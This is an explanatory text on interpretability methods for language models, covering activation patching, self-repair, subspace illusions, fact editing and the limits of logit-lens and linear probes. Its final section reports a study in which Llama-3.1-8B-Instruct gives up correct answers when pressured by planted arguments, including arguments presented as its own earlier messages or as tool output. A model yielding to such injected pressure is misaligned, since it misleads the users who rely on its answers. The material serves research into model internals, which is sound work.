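The slope of an average curve can also be misleading. If recovery jumps from 0 to 1 at layer 18 for some prompts and at layer 26 for others, the average rises more gradually than the curve for any single prompt. Plotting the individual curves shows the separate jumps.

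### Restoring an answer or breaking it

Researchers often call one run "clean" and the other "corrupted". Copying activations from the clean run into the corrupted one, which Heimersheim and Nanda call denoising, shows which activations can restore a behaviour. Copying in the opposite direction, which they call noising, shows which activations are necessary for the behaviour. When each prompt names a different landmark, a single patch does both, restoring "Rome" and removing "Paris". When the corrupted prompt has no clear answer of its own, the two directions can give different results for the same component.

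Suppose two attention heads, A and B, contribute to the answer "Rome".

| How the heads combine | Restore A alone | Corrupt A alone |
|---|---|---|
| The model needs both | No effect, because B is still corrupted | The answer breaks |
| Either head is enough | The answer returns | No effect, because B still works |

A search that only restores heads would miss both heads in the first pair, and a search that only corrupts them would miss both in the second. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves a version of this result for an idealised model. In that model, the effect of patching a component depends on how much its signal differs between the two prompts, while the effect of removing it depends on the signal's strength in the prompt under test. Neither quantity limits the other. If several components each carry enough of the difference to change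 the answer, patching any one of them will change it, even though no single one is necessary.

A patch at layer 28 also copies everything that the first 27 layers computed at that position. If it restores the answer, the earlier components may still have been important, because the copied vector includes their contribution.

### Choosing the contrast

The second prompt determines what a patch can reveal, so Heimersheim and Nanda compare several second prompts for the Colosseum example. A prompt about the Louvre helps locate where the model processes the landmark. An Italian translation helps locate where it processes the language, and changing "the city of" to "the country of" helps locate where it selects which fact to recall. For multiple-choice questions, Wong and colleagues used two kinds of second prompt, one that changed the correct option's symbol and another that changed its content.

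Even within a single sentence, what a search finds can depend on which words are changed. GPT-2 small has three heads that copy the right name to the output in sentences like "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to". *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* reports that the search found at most one of these heads when the second "John" was changed. Almost every version of the method found all three when the first "John" and "Mary" were changed instead.

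Some early studies added strong random noise to the vectors of the key words instead of using a second prompt, then restored activations from the original run. The same paper compared this method with swapping in a similar name, using GPT-2 XL and 145 pairs of factual prompts. When the experimenters restored MLP outputs, noise produced a clear peak around layer 16, but the swap produced a barely visible one. Across settings, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with the swap.

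This is probably because noise disrupts other parts of the computation. On ordinary Mary-and-John sentences, the name-copying heads put 58% of their attention on the right name. After a swap, they behaved the same way with the names' roles exchanged, but after noise they split their attention, with 26% on one name and 21% on the other. Restoring an earlier group of heads that guides them gave a recovery of 1.04 after a swap but only 0.49 after noise. For some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J, however, the swap gave a sharper peak than noise did.

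### How much to patch, and from how many prompts

Patching the whole residual-stream vector is a good starting point because it contains everything the model has written at that position. A researcher can then patch one attention block, MLP block or head at a time within the layers where recovery rises. Replacing a head's output at every token tests its total contribution, while replacing it only at "of" tests its contribution at that token.

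Patching several neighbouring layers together makes weak effects easier to see but harder to locate. In GPT-2 XL, restoring windows of 3, 5 or 10 MLP blocks gave peak effects 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times the sum of the individual blocks' effects. The blocks may complete a calculation together that none can complete alone, or the window may shut out corrupted information that would otherwise enter between them. Either way, the result applies to the whole window, not to its middle layer alone.

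The source can be an average over many prompts. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) uses word lists such as "Hot → Cold, Big → Small, Clean → ?", where the task is to give the opposite. In the corrupted version, unrelated words replace the first member of each example pair, so the examples no longer demonstrate a rule. The experimenters averaged each head's output over many intact lists, inserted the average into a corrupted one and measured how much the probability of "Dirty" rose. Averaging keeps what the lists share and removes their individual details. It would not suit a search for where a model recalls one particular fact, because averaging over landmarks would mix their cities.

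Vectors found in this way do not work equally well in every model. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested two kinds on up to 36 models from 14 families. One kind is a layer's activation copied from a single prompt with worked examples, and the other is the sum of the averaged outputs of selected heads. The researchers inserted each vector into prompts without examples to see whether the model would still perform the task. Performance varied greatly between models, even after a search for the best layer. These results concern steering rather than localisation, but they are a good reason to repeat a patching experiment on each new model instead of assuming the same layers or heads will matter.

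Controls help show what information a successful patch carried. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) uses two controls when patching attention heads. The first uses a source prompt that follows the same rule but contains different tokens, so any remaining recovery must come from information that doesn't depend on the particular tokens. The second patches an equal number of random heads at the same positions. The paper attributes an effect to the chosen heads only if patching from the matched source produces more recovery than both controls.

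### Patching a path and estimating patches from gradients

An ordinary patch to head A affects everything downstream, so it doesn't show whether A influences the answer directly or through head B. To distinguish the two, path patching replaces A's contribution only in the input to B and leaves what every other component receives from A unchanged. If the answer changes, A influences it through B. Darade and Thorat used the same idea when they replaced only what the output positions received from one token.

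Large models make exhaustive searches slow. With 32 layers, 32 heads per layer and ten tokens, patching each head at each position takes 10,240 runs. Attribution patching estimates all these effects from one source run, one destination run and one backward pass, which calculates how sensitive the output is to each activation:

$$\Delta\text{LD} \approx (h_{\text{source}} - h_{\text{destination}}) \cdot \frac{\partial\,\text{LD}}{\partial h_{\text{destination}}}$$

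This estimate treats the rest of the network as linear around the destination run. Suppose a later neuron outputs zero for all negative inputs, and its input is negative in the destination run. Its derivative is then zero, so the estimate assigns no effect to the path through it, even if the real patch would make the neuron's input positive and change the answer. The estimate can also fail when large positive and negative effects nearly cancel.

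*When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) adds a second-order term, which accounts for some of the curvature that the linear estimate misses. It also describes Guided-AP, which runs a few exact patches and uses them to correct the remaining estimates. For most studies, it is sensible to use the estimates to shortlist components and then patch the most promising ones in full.

### When other components compensate

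An attention head can contribute strongly to "Rome" and still appear unimportant when a researcher removes it, because later components compensate. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues found this compensation in a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family (*The Hydra Effect*, 2023). On 1,209 factual prompts, they replaced the output of one layer's attention or MLP block with its output on another prompt. In one example, disrupting attention at layer 18 made attention at layer 20 contribute more to the answer. Some late MLP blocks that normally reduce the top answer's score also reduced it less after the disruption. In the middle layers, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

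Rushing and Nanda (2024) measured such compensation in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*. They compared how much the right token's logit changed when a component was removed with the component's direct effect, the amount its own output adds to that logit. If a head adds 0.5 and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up 0.3. They tested individual heads in several models, including Pythia-1B on a million tokens of ordinary text. The models partly compensated for the removal of many heads in later layers, but the amount varied widely from token to token and sometimes exceeded the head's original contribution.

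Part of the effect comes from normalisation. Removing a head that agrees with the rest of the residual stream makes the final vector shorter. Normalisation then divides by a smaller number, which enlarges everything that remains. If $S$ and $S'$ are the divisors before and after the removal, and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect, then with no other response from the model

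$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

Suppose the right token's logit is 15, the head contributed 0.5, and $S/S'$ is 1.02. The first term adds 0.30 and the second subtracts 0.51, so the logit falls by only 0.21. The 2% change in the divisor has offset more than half of the head's contribution. The logit difference is less affected because normalisation enlarges both cities' logits by the same factor. If Rome leads Paris by 3 and the head contributed 0.5 to that lead, the lead falls by 0.45.

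Rushing and Nanda's rough estimate is that normalisation accounts for about 30% of the compensation. Small groups of MLP neurons account for some of the rest. These neurons partly erase the head's contribution in a normal run, so they have less to erase when the head is removed.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that this kind of standing opposition explains compensation in general. They asked four models whether statements were true or false, and found one or two neurons in each that accounted for 53–57% of the preference for the right verdict. They then set those neurons to a range of values, described by a dose $\lambda$. At $\lambda = 1$ the neurons keep their normal values, at $\lambda = -1$ they take the values from the matching statement with the opposite verdict, and at $\lambda = 0$ they are halfway between. For each later component $r$, they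 fitted a line to its contribution to the verdict:

$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\lambda$$

Lines fitted to the later components' contributions at three doses predicted their contributions at doses in between fairly well, with an $R^2$ of 0.65 to 0.91 depending on the model. The contribution of a backup that switches on only after a failure would stay flat and then rise. Of 81 later components, 52 had a reliably negative slope, meaning that they opposed the main neurons' signal more strongly as it grew. Another 16 reinforced the signal. On this account, removing a component reduces opposition that was already active.

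A single removal cannot show whether backup heads switch on abruptly or respond gradually, because it compares only two points. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026), for example, describes a backup head in GPT-2 small whose direct contribution rose from +0.07 to +0.21 after the main name-copying heads were removed. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removed ten heads from Pythia-410M one by one. As more heads were removed, the backup response grew and the existing suppression faded almost to nothing, which suggests a gradual process. But cutting only the direct connections from the removed heads to selected backup heads did not reproduce the backups' response, so at least part of the signal must reach them indirectly.

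Evidence for a single explanation is still limited. Ahmad and colleagues studied one main task and chose later components whose output directions pointed towards or away from words about truth and falsity. Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the response they examined, far less than Rushing and Nanda estimated. Part of the reason may be that Ahmad and colleagues measured a difference between logits.

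Patching is still useful despite compensation, because if later components restore 70% of an effect, the remaining 30% is often visible. Rushing and Nanda also note that finding important components only requires separating large effects from small ones, and a few components usually have much larger effects than the rest. Patching is less reliable in borderline cases, and on some prompts the compensation may be complete. A researcher who finds that removing a head has no effect can try removing it together with likely backups, or restoring it in a corrupted run.

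Patching the whole residual stream at a position avoids much of the problem. The later layers at that position receive exactly the vector they received in the source run, so they have no missing piece to replace, although they still read other positions from the destination run. Swapping activations between matched prompts also gives a dose of −1 in every pair, whereas the dose varies between pairs when an activation is replaced with zeros or a dataset average.

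### States that the model never produces

Patching part of an activation can create a combination that no prompt would produce. Suppose all natural activations for a class fall within a circle of radius 1. The source activation is (1, 0) and the destination activation is (0, 1). Copying only the first number gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, 1.41 from the centre. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove that patching coordinates will eventually create such points for almost any shape of natural distribution. They also observed unnatural states with three common techniques, including adding the average difference between two classes.

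These states can produce the expected answer for the wrong reason. Grant and colleagues built a small network with three hidden units, in which a positive total means class A. Natural examples of class A activate one of the first two units, and the third is always inactive. When they added the average difference between the classes to one class B example, the output changed to A, but only the third unit was active. The patch appeared to confirm that the difference vector carries the class, although the network had used a route that no natural example uses. After they moved the patched activation back into the region spanned by natural class A examples, the third unit became inactive and the output no longer changed.

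An unnatural state is harmless if it differs from a normal one only in directions that the later layers don't use, because the difference then cannot affect the answer. Whether a deviation matters also depends on the claim. The route the network takes matters for explaining how the model normally answers, but it may not matter to someone who wants to change the output.

Grant and colleagues recommend measuring how far patched activations are from natural ones and repeating the intervention in other contexts, since a patch that looks harmless in one context can change the answer in another. They also penalised unnatural states while searching for directions to patch. On an artificial task, this cut the distance between the patched and natural distributions from 0.032 to 0.007 without reducing accuracy.

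Copying a complete residual-stream vector is safer in this respect because the model produced that vector on a real prompt. The combination of this vector and the new prompt can still be unnatural, since the answer position carries information about the Colosseum while the rest of the prompt names the Eiffel Tower.

### The subspace illusion

Researchers sometimes patch a single direction within an activation instead of the entire vector. The direction may come from a linear probe or from distributed alignment search, which looks for directions whose replacement changes the answer as a hypothesis predicts. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) warned in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that such a patch can change the answer even when the model does not normally use that direction.

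A two-number activation shows how. Suppose the first number is +1 on Rome prompts and −1 on Paris prompts, but no later layer reads it. The second number is 0 on every prompt, but if it were to increase, later layers would favour Rome. The model gets its actual answer through a different component. Now patch along the diagonal direction $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$, copying from a Rome prompt with activation (1, 0) into a Paris prompt with activation (−1, 0):

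$$h_{\text{patched}} = \begin{pmatrix}-1\\0\end{pmatrix} + \left[v \cdot \begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix} - v \cdot \begin{pmatrix}-1\\0\end{pmatrix}\right] v = \begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix}$$

The second number is now 1, so the output moves towards Rome. The patch has used a difference in the first number, which the model doesn't use, to activate the second, which was dormant. Copying the whole activation gives (1, 0), which has no effect because the second number stays at 0. Researchers should therefore be suspicious when patching one direction works much better than patching the entire vector.

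Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) replied that the definition of an illusion is too broad, because intuitive and desirable explanations can also meet it. They attributed the illusions found in real models to the way Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated the directions. This weakens the case for rejecting a direction simply because part of it is unused, but a patch can still change the answer through a route that no ordinary prompt activates, as in the two-number example. Grant and colleagues point out that dormant directions, by definition, do not vary between inputs, so any movement along them produces an unnatural state.

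Testing a direction on new cases gives better evidence than testing it on the task used to find it. In their study of in-context rules, Thavarasa and Sukumar looked for a subspace that routes the result of a test to the right answer word. Subspaces trained on "dog" and "cat" swapped those answers on held-out items with up to 100% accuracy, but in all three models they had almost no effect on "fox" and "owl". In Gemma-3-4B, the subspace still worked 98% of the time when the prompt was in another language and the answers remained "dog" and "cat". It evidently carried a preference between those two words. The failure to transfer rules out a general routing mechanism, but it does not prove that the patch used a dormant route.

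Another check is to patch along a random direction of the same length as the learned one. This gave a recovery of 0.03, compared with 0.67 along the learned direction.

### Localising a fact and editing it

Meng and colleagues (2022) reasoned that the best place to change a fact might be the layer where patching finds the answer, such as "Rome". In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, they used noise-based patching to trace facts to middle MLP layers at the last token of the subject, then developed a method for editing the weights there.

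In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) compared the layers that patching highlighted for each fact with the layers where an edit successfully replaced it. The patching results gave essentially no guidance about which layer to edit. They also tried other kinds of edit, such as erasing or amplifying a fact. For one kind, the patching results were related to the edit's success, but the choice of layer still predicted success much better.

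This makes sense because an edit succeeds if it writes a strong enough signal for the new answer anywhere that later layers can read it, and the residual stream has many such places. Patching instead tests which existing activations matter on the prompts being tested. Makelov and colleagues suggested a related explanation, that some edits work through the same kind of dormant route as an illusory subspace patch.

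Some of the mismatch may also come from the localisation method. The middle-layer peak in GPT-2 XL was prominent when the experimenters used random noise but barely visible when they swapped landmarks, so a different form of patching could have highlighted different layers. Given Hase and colleagues' result, anyone who wants to edit a fact should try the edit at several layers and measure the results directly. The result does not show, however, that patching gives a false account of how the model recalls the fact.

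## Why a layer can favour one answer without separating right from wrong

Suppose a researcher asks a model 1,000 questions like "Is the Colosseum in Rome?", half with the true answer "yes" and half "no". At layer 20, the logit lens ranks "yes" above "no" on almost every question, but a linear probe on the same activations barely predicts which answer is true. With two candidate answers, the lens is itself a linear probe, so it cannot have found an answer that the probe missed.

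### The logit lens as a probe with fixed weights

Many models, including the Llama family, normalise an activation $h$ by dividing it by its root mean square $r(h)$ and multiplying each number by a learned scale $g$. The lens's logit difference is then

$$\text{LD}(h) = \frac{w \cdot h}{r(h)}, \qquad w = g \odot (u_{\text{yes}} - u_{\text{no}})$$

where $\odot$ means multiplying two vectors number by number. Since $r(h)$ is always positive, the lens prefers "yes" exactly when $w \cdot h$ is above zero. This is a linear classifier whose weights come from the model and whose threshold is zero. A trained probe can choose any weights and any threshold, including these, so some linear probe can always match the lens.

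Models such as GPT-2 use a normalisation that also adds a learned offset. The offset adds a constant to the logit difference after the division, so the threshold for the original activation depends on that activation's size. The lens is then a linear probe on the normalised activation, but not exactly one on $h$, so the researcher can train the probe on the normalised activation instead.

If the lens still seems to succeed where the probe fails, the cause must be the labels, the threshold or the probe's training. To check the training, the researcher can score $w \cdot h$ on the probe's test questions, using the probe's labels. If the lens's weights do better than the learned ones, the probe was probably trained with too little data or too strong a penalty.

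Mismatched labels are easy to overlook. *Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models* (2026) calculates two quantities at every layer: the "truth margin", which is the lens's logit for the correct answer minus its highest logit for any other, and the prediction of a probe trained to tell whether the model's answer is correct. If the only answers are "yes" and "no", the truth margin is LD when the correct answer is "yes" and −LD when it is "no". Calculating the margin requires the answer key, which the probe doesn't have, so the margin can be positive on most questions at a layer where no linear probe can predict correctness.

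The logit lens's fixed weights also have advantages. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) found that the lens strongly predicted where steering would work, even though it measures alignment with only one direction.

### A constant push towards "yes"

Let $t$ be +1 when the true answer is "yes" and −1 when it is "no". Suppose the lens's logit difference at layer 20 is

$$\text{LD} = 2 + 0.3t + \varepsilon$$

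where $\varepsilon$ is random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The 2 is an output bias, a push towards "yes" on every question. Only the $0.3t$ depends on the truth.

| | True answer "yes" | True answer "no" | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average logit difference | 2.3 | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| Lens prefers "yes" | 98.9% | 95.5% | 97.2% |
| Lens is right, threshold at 0 | 98.9% | 4.5% | 51.7% |
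| Lens is right, threshold at 2 | 61.8% | 61.8% | 61.8% |

The lens gives "yes" the higher score 97% of the time but is right only 52% of the time. Moving the threshold to 2 raises its accuracy to 62%, the best possible with this score. The AUC stays at 0.66 because it doesn't depend on the threshold. A trained probe could do better only by using information about $t$ in other directions.

The lens gives the right answer 99% of the time on questions whose answer is "yes", so someone who tested only those questions might conclude that the model had computed the answer by layer 20. The average truth margin would be just as misleading, because it is 2.3 on those questions but 0.3 on the balanced set.

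A layer's push towards one answer may not reach the output, because later layers can cancel it, as happens with the logit lens's bias towards certain tokens. Activation patching can miss the push because swapping activations between a "yes" question and a "no" question leaves it in place when both activations contain it.

### Correctness depends on two answers at once

Even without a constant push, a linear probe may be unable to detect whether the true answer and the model's answer match, as in the four-landmark example. Let $g$ now be the model's answer, again +1 for "yes" and −1 for "no". The model is right when $t$ and $g$ are equal, that is, when $tg = 1$. This is the opposite of exclusive or (XOR), a logical function that is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. Reversing the labels makes the problem no easier for a linear probe.

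Suppose the activation stores the two answers along separate directions, so any linear score has the form $\alpha t + \beta g$ plus noise. With $\alpha = \beta = 1$ and no noise, the scores are as follows.

| True answer | Model's answer | Model right? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | +2 |
| no | no | yes | −2 |
| yes | no | no | 0 |
| no | yes | no | 0 |

If all four rows are equally common, a randomly chosen right answer outscores a randomly chosen wrong one exactly half the time, so the AUC is 0.5. It stays at 0.5 with other weights, because right answers score $\pm(\alpha + \beta)$ and wrong answers $\pm(\alpha - \beta)$. Both groups are symmetric around zero, so neither tends to score higher. Adding symmetric noise doesn't change the AUC.

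Accuracy can still reach 75%, because a threshold of 1 classifies every row correctly except the second. An accuracy of 75% is therefore compatible with an AUC of 0.5, so researchers should report both. Logistic regression would usually not find this threshold, because right and wrong answers have the same average activation and the weights that minimise its loss are therefore all zero.

*Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) confirmed the basic result on artificial vectors of 64 numbers that encoded two binary inputs. A linear probe predicted whether the inputs matched with 50.1% accuracy. A quadratic probe, which can multiply pairs of these numbers, reached 100%.

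The result changes if the model favours one answer. For example, the model might say "yes" 90% of the time regardless of the truth, while a probe reads only the true answer and predicts that the model is right whenever that answer is "yes".

| True answer | Model's answer | Share of questions | Model right? | Probe's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 45% | yes | right |
| no | yes | 45% | no | wrong |
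| yes | no | 5% | no | right |
| no | no | 5% | yes | wrong |

The model is right on half the questions, and the probe predicts whether it is right with 90% accuracy. The probe only detects whether the true answer is "yes", but this is enough because the model nearly always answers "yes". When the model answers "no", the probe is wrong every time, so reporting accuracy separately for each of the model's answers exposes the problem. The probe has not found a correctness signal, but it does show that the activation contains the true answer even when the model gives the other one.

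### Networks that store the combination

The AUC of 0.5 depends on no direction in the activation carrying the product $tg$. A network could compute this product and write it to a third direction, where a linear probe could read correctness. Language models seem to store such combinations surprisingly often.

A 2024 experiment on Meta's LLaMA-2-13B used statements about the locations of cities. Half began with "Alice:" and half with "Bob:", and half contained the word "not". At layer 14, a linear probe could detect almost perfectly whether exactly one of "Alice" and "not" was present, although the model had no obvious use for this fact. When the experimenter shuffled the model's weights, probes could still detect each word, but the probe for the combination no longer beat the 75% accuracy that a single threshold can reach. Training had therefore made the combination readable.

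This finding made it unclear why probes ever work on new data. If $b$ is constant in the training set, a probe cannot distinguish a feature $a$ from the XOR of $a$ and $b$, and the two give opposite predictions once $b$ changes. *Compressed Computation* (2025) offers an explanation from a small artificial network in which XORs were linearly readable, but only with larger weights. In the worked example, the weights for the XOR are about 2.4 times as large overall as those for the basic feature. A regularisation penalty therefore steers the probe towards the basic feature.

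The same preference can be a problem for correctness probes. If a model nearly always says "yes", it is right almost exactly when the true answer is "yes", so the labels for correctness and the true answer nearly match. A regularised probe will then tend to learn the true answer, even if the activation also contains a weaker correctness signal.

*Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* found that, in two small Pythia models, XOR required a quadratic probe and the equivalent function of three features required a cubic one. This need not contradict the LLaMA result, because those probes received only the scores of other probes, one for each basic feature, and so could not use any separate direction in which the model had stored the combination.

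### Stored as a direction but not readable by a probe

A linear probe can also fail on a feature that the model stores in the simplest possible way. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, distinguish linear representation, where an activation is a sum of feature vectors, from linear accessibility, where a linear probe can recover each feature's value. If feature $i$ has value $z_i$ and vector $a_i$, a probe with weights $b_i$ reads

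$$b_i \cdot h = z_i\,(b_i \cdot a_i) + \sum_{j \neq i} z_j\,(b_i \cdot a_j)$$

The sum on the right is interference from other features. Suppose the feature "Rome" has the vector (1, 0) and "Italian" has (0.6, 0.8). Taking the dot product with the "Rome" vector gives 0.6 for a prompt where only the "Italian" feature is present. The weights (1, −0.75) give 1 for "Rome" and 0 for "Italian", so the best direction for reading a feature can differ from the one in which the model stores it.

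A trained probe can make this adjustment, but the logit lens cannot. A feature that is present in every prompt and overlaps with the lens's weights adds roughly the same amount to the lens's output each time, so interference is one possible source of a constant push toward one answer.

Even the best linear probe cannot avoid all interference when many features are active at once. Suppose any $k$ of $m$ features can be active together. A nonlinear decoder can recover them from a vector whose number of dimensions is proportional to $k\log(m/k)$. Garg and colleagues proved that linear probes need at least on the order of $(k^2/\log k)\log(m/k)$ dimensions, and that on the order of $k^2 \log m$ is enough. Doubling the number of active features therefore roughly doubles the number of dimensions a nonlinear decoder needs, but nearly quadruples the number linear probes need.

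These bounds show that a linear probe can fail even when the model stores the feature as a direction. They apply when every feature must be readable in every possible combination, so they do not imply that any particular feature, such as a landmark's city, is unreadable in a real model.

### What correctness probes detect

Real activations also contain information that correlates with correctness but doesn't depend on the particular answer, such as how familiar the question is. A probe can use this information before the model has written anything. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) recorded the activations of six models at the end of each question. Their probe was the difference between a model's average activations on questions it went on to get right and on those it went on to get wrong.

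Directions learned from trivia questions predicted whether the model would answer other trivia questions correctly, with an AUC of 0.73–0.83. The AUC was similar for questions about which country a city is in (0.73–0.88) and for simple sums (0.78–0.86). On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems that require several steps of reasoning, the directions did little or no better than chance (0.50–0.60).

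As a baseline, Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained classifiers on the question text alone. On trivia, these did better than probes on the activations for five of the six models, but on cities they did worse for all six. The activations evidently contain something that transfers better than the wording of the question.

The scores may reflect familiarity. Questions that a model answered with "I don't know" had especially low scores. Among Mistral 7B's wrong answers, one of the highest scores went to a question about A. A. Milne's birth year, which the model gave as 1892 instead of 1882. A familiarity signal would be high for a famous author whether or not the model gets the date right.

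Comparing two answers to the same question removes differences in difficulty. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* did this for logic puzzles, probing the first 48 tokens of the model's reasoning, before it had stated an answer. Across questions, the probe's AUC was 0.683, against 0.681 for a baseline using token probabilities and facts about the puzzle. Within a question, the probe scored the right answer higher than the wrong one in 74% of 73 pairs, compared with 52% for the baseline.

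However, a classifier that used weighted word counts from the same 48 tokens did just as well (75%). In a larger set of pairs, the probe scored the right answer higher 76% of the time when the model reached the wrong answer sooner, but only 52% of the time otherwise. The probe may therefore have detected signs that the model was moving quickly to an answer, which are also visible in the text.

Wording can mislead probes that choose between answers supplied by the researcher. In *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction* (2026), a probe on a single layer chose the right answer to 68.6% of science questions, compared with 62.2% for a classifier that used only the changes between layers. The activations in the probe's layer revealed more about the wording of the answers than the changes between layers did. On unfamiliar reasoning benchmarks, the probe's lead shrank from 6.4 percentage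 points to 0.9.

A probe can also detect an error in the prompt without being able to predict whether the model will answer wrongly. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) gave models multi-step arithmetic problems and replaced the answer to an earlier step with a wrong number. Their probes distinguished corrupted prompts from clean ones with an AUC above 0.98 in all five model set-ups, but scored only 0.47–0.53 at predicting which corruptions would lead to a wrong final answer.

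The test does not show that the activations lack information about failure. It reused probes trained to detect corruption, but every prompt in the failure test was corrupted, so there was no difference in corruption for the probes to detect. The failure label also covered only problems that the model could solve without the corruption, so the comparison group included problems that it got wrong either way. In standard mode, the models solved only 23–31% of the clean problems. A probe trained directly on whether the final answer was wrong would be a fairer test.

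A probe may also separate true from false using features that have little effect on the model's answer. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) examined a True/False probe for Gemma-2-9B-Instruct with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few learned features. The features most aligned with the probe overlapped by only about 12% with those the model's behaviour was most sensitive to. Removing features important to both the probe and the model's behaviour changed up to 27% of the model's outputs. Removing the same number of features that mattered only to the probe changed 6%, and removing random features changed 1%.

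### A preference for a letter

On a multiple-choice question, the model has to turn its chosen option into a letter, and this step can introduce a push towards one answer. *How LLMs Are Persuaded* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of attention head. "Correct letter heads", which Lieberum and colleagues identified in DeepMind's Chinchilla in 2023, attend to the option labels and copy a letter to the output. "Decision heads" attend mainly to the line breaks after the options and read from them which option to choose.

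This division suggests how a model could choose the right option but give the wrong letter. Suppose the copying step adds 1.5 to the logit of the chosen option's letter, while a fixed preference adds 2 to the logit of A. The model will always answer A. If the correct answers are spread evenly over four letters, it will be right 25% of the time, even if it always chooses the correct option and a probe can read that choice perfectly.

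Rotating the options so that each appears once under every letter reveals the choice. Averaged over the four versions, the fixed letter preference adds 0.5 to every option and so doesn't affect the comparison, while the chosen option gets an extra 1.5.

It is not known how much of the letter bias in real models arises at the copying step. Wong and colleagues, who found that the chosen option becomes decodable before its letter, did not measure position bias. *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (2025) provides indirect evidence from models that answer questions about images. It varied the option symbols, in one case using Greek letters, and found that accuracy was higher for sets of symbols where the copying heads attended more decisively to a single symbol. This correlation doesn't establish that the attention pattern caused the difference in accuracy.

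### Separating a push from a signal

The simplest check is to subtract the layer's average push towards one answer. The researcher calculates the lens's average logit difference separately for questions whose true answer is "yes" and questions whose true answer is "no", then uses the midpoint as the threshold on new questions. In the example, the midpoint of 2.3 and 1.7 is 2, and accuracy rises from 52% to 62%. A plain average over all the questions gives the same threshold only if the two answers are equally common. If 90% of the true answers were "yes", the plain average would be 2.24 and would include some of the signal that separates "yes" from "no".

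Swapping the answer symbols separates the push from the signal one question at a time. Suppose the model must reply A for "yes" and B for "no", and then the reverse. If $p$ is the push towards the letter A and $s$ is the preference for "yes", the logit differences between A and B in the two versions are

$$D_1 = p + s, \qquad D_2 = p - s$$

Half the sum of $D_1$ and $D_2$ gives $p$, and half their difference gives $s$. If $D_1$ is 2.3 and $D_2$ is 1.7, the push $p$ is 2.0 and the preference $s$ for "yes" is only 0.3. That preference may be a general bias towards "yes". The researcher can check this by asking matching questions with the opposite true answer, such as "Is the Colosseum in Paris?".

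An antisymmetric ranking probe compares two candidate answers, A and B, to the same question. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* uses the score

$$s(A, B) = w \cdot (h_A - h_B)$$

with no constant term. Swapping the candidates reverses the sign, so the probe cannot favour whichever comes first. An earlier probe by the same author had done exactly that. Its training data presented the candidates in random order, but the tests always put the better answer first, which inflated its accuracy.

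This probe can also test whether the activation contains the combination of the true answer and the candidate. Suppose the researcher runs the question once with each candidate, and the activation is $ta + gb + tgc$, where $g$ now stands for the candidate and $a$, $b$ and $c$ are vectors. Subtracting the wrong candidate's activation from the right one's gives

$$h_{\text{right}} - h_{\text{wrong}} = 2g_{\text{right}}\,b + 2c$$

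The true answer's vector $a$ cancels, as does anything else that depends only on the question, such as its difficulty. The term with $b$ changes sign depending on whether "yes" or "no" is right, so on balanced questions it cannot help the probe. Only $c$ consistently favours the right candidate. If the model does not store the combination, this probe will do no better than chance.

None of these checks shows whether the push affects the model's output. To test that, the researcher can patch the average offset. Let $m$ be the average of $w \cdot h$ on a balanced set of questions. Replacing each activation with

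$$h' = h - \frac{m}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\,w$$

lowers every lens score by the same amount before normalisation, while preserving the differences between questions. If the model then says "no" more often on both kinds of question, later layers were using the push. If nothing changes, they may have been ignoring it or cancelling it. Removing a random vector of the same length provides a control.

### Applying a frozen probe to new conditions

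Researchers train a frozen probe under one condition and apply it unchanged under another. If its accuracy falls to chance, the probe no longer detects the signal, whereas accuracy far below chance means its directions now consistently point to a different answer. For instance, a probe trained on questions where the model answers "yes" could predict correctness perfectly by detecting whether the true answer is "yes", but it would then be wrong every time the model answers "no".

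Kumarappan and Mujoo used this test to study how peer pressure changes a model's answers. They selected 400 multiple-choice questions that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered correctly with a probability above 0.8. They then added arguments written by three other models for a wrong answer. They had trained the probe on prompts without pressure to predict the correct letter. The table shows the probe's accuracy at the last layer, compared with 25% for guessing.

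| Pressure in the prompt | Accuracy of the frozen probe |
|---|---|
| Weak arguments, with no names or claim of agreement | 88.5% |
| One user insisting on the wrong answer | 35.5% |
| Three named models agreeing on the wrong answer | 18.75% |
| The same arguments, presented as Llama's own earlier messages | 1.5% |
| Weak arguments, presented as the output of a tool | 0.5% |

The 88.5% shows that extra text alone does not make the probe fail. The 18.75% is 75 of 400 questions, about three standard deviations below the 100 expected from guessing, while the 1.5% is only six questions. Kumarappan and Mujoo conclude that strong pressure replaces the right answer with the wrong one rather than just weakening the signal.

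That conclusion depends on what the probe learned. Llama had answered all the training questions correctly, so the probe may have learned to read the letter Llama was about to produce rather than the correct letter. In that case, its low accuracy means only that Llama was about to give the wrong letter, and the correct letter might still be decodable from another direction. Training a new probe on the pressured prompts, with the correct letters as labels, would test this.

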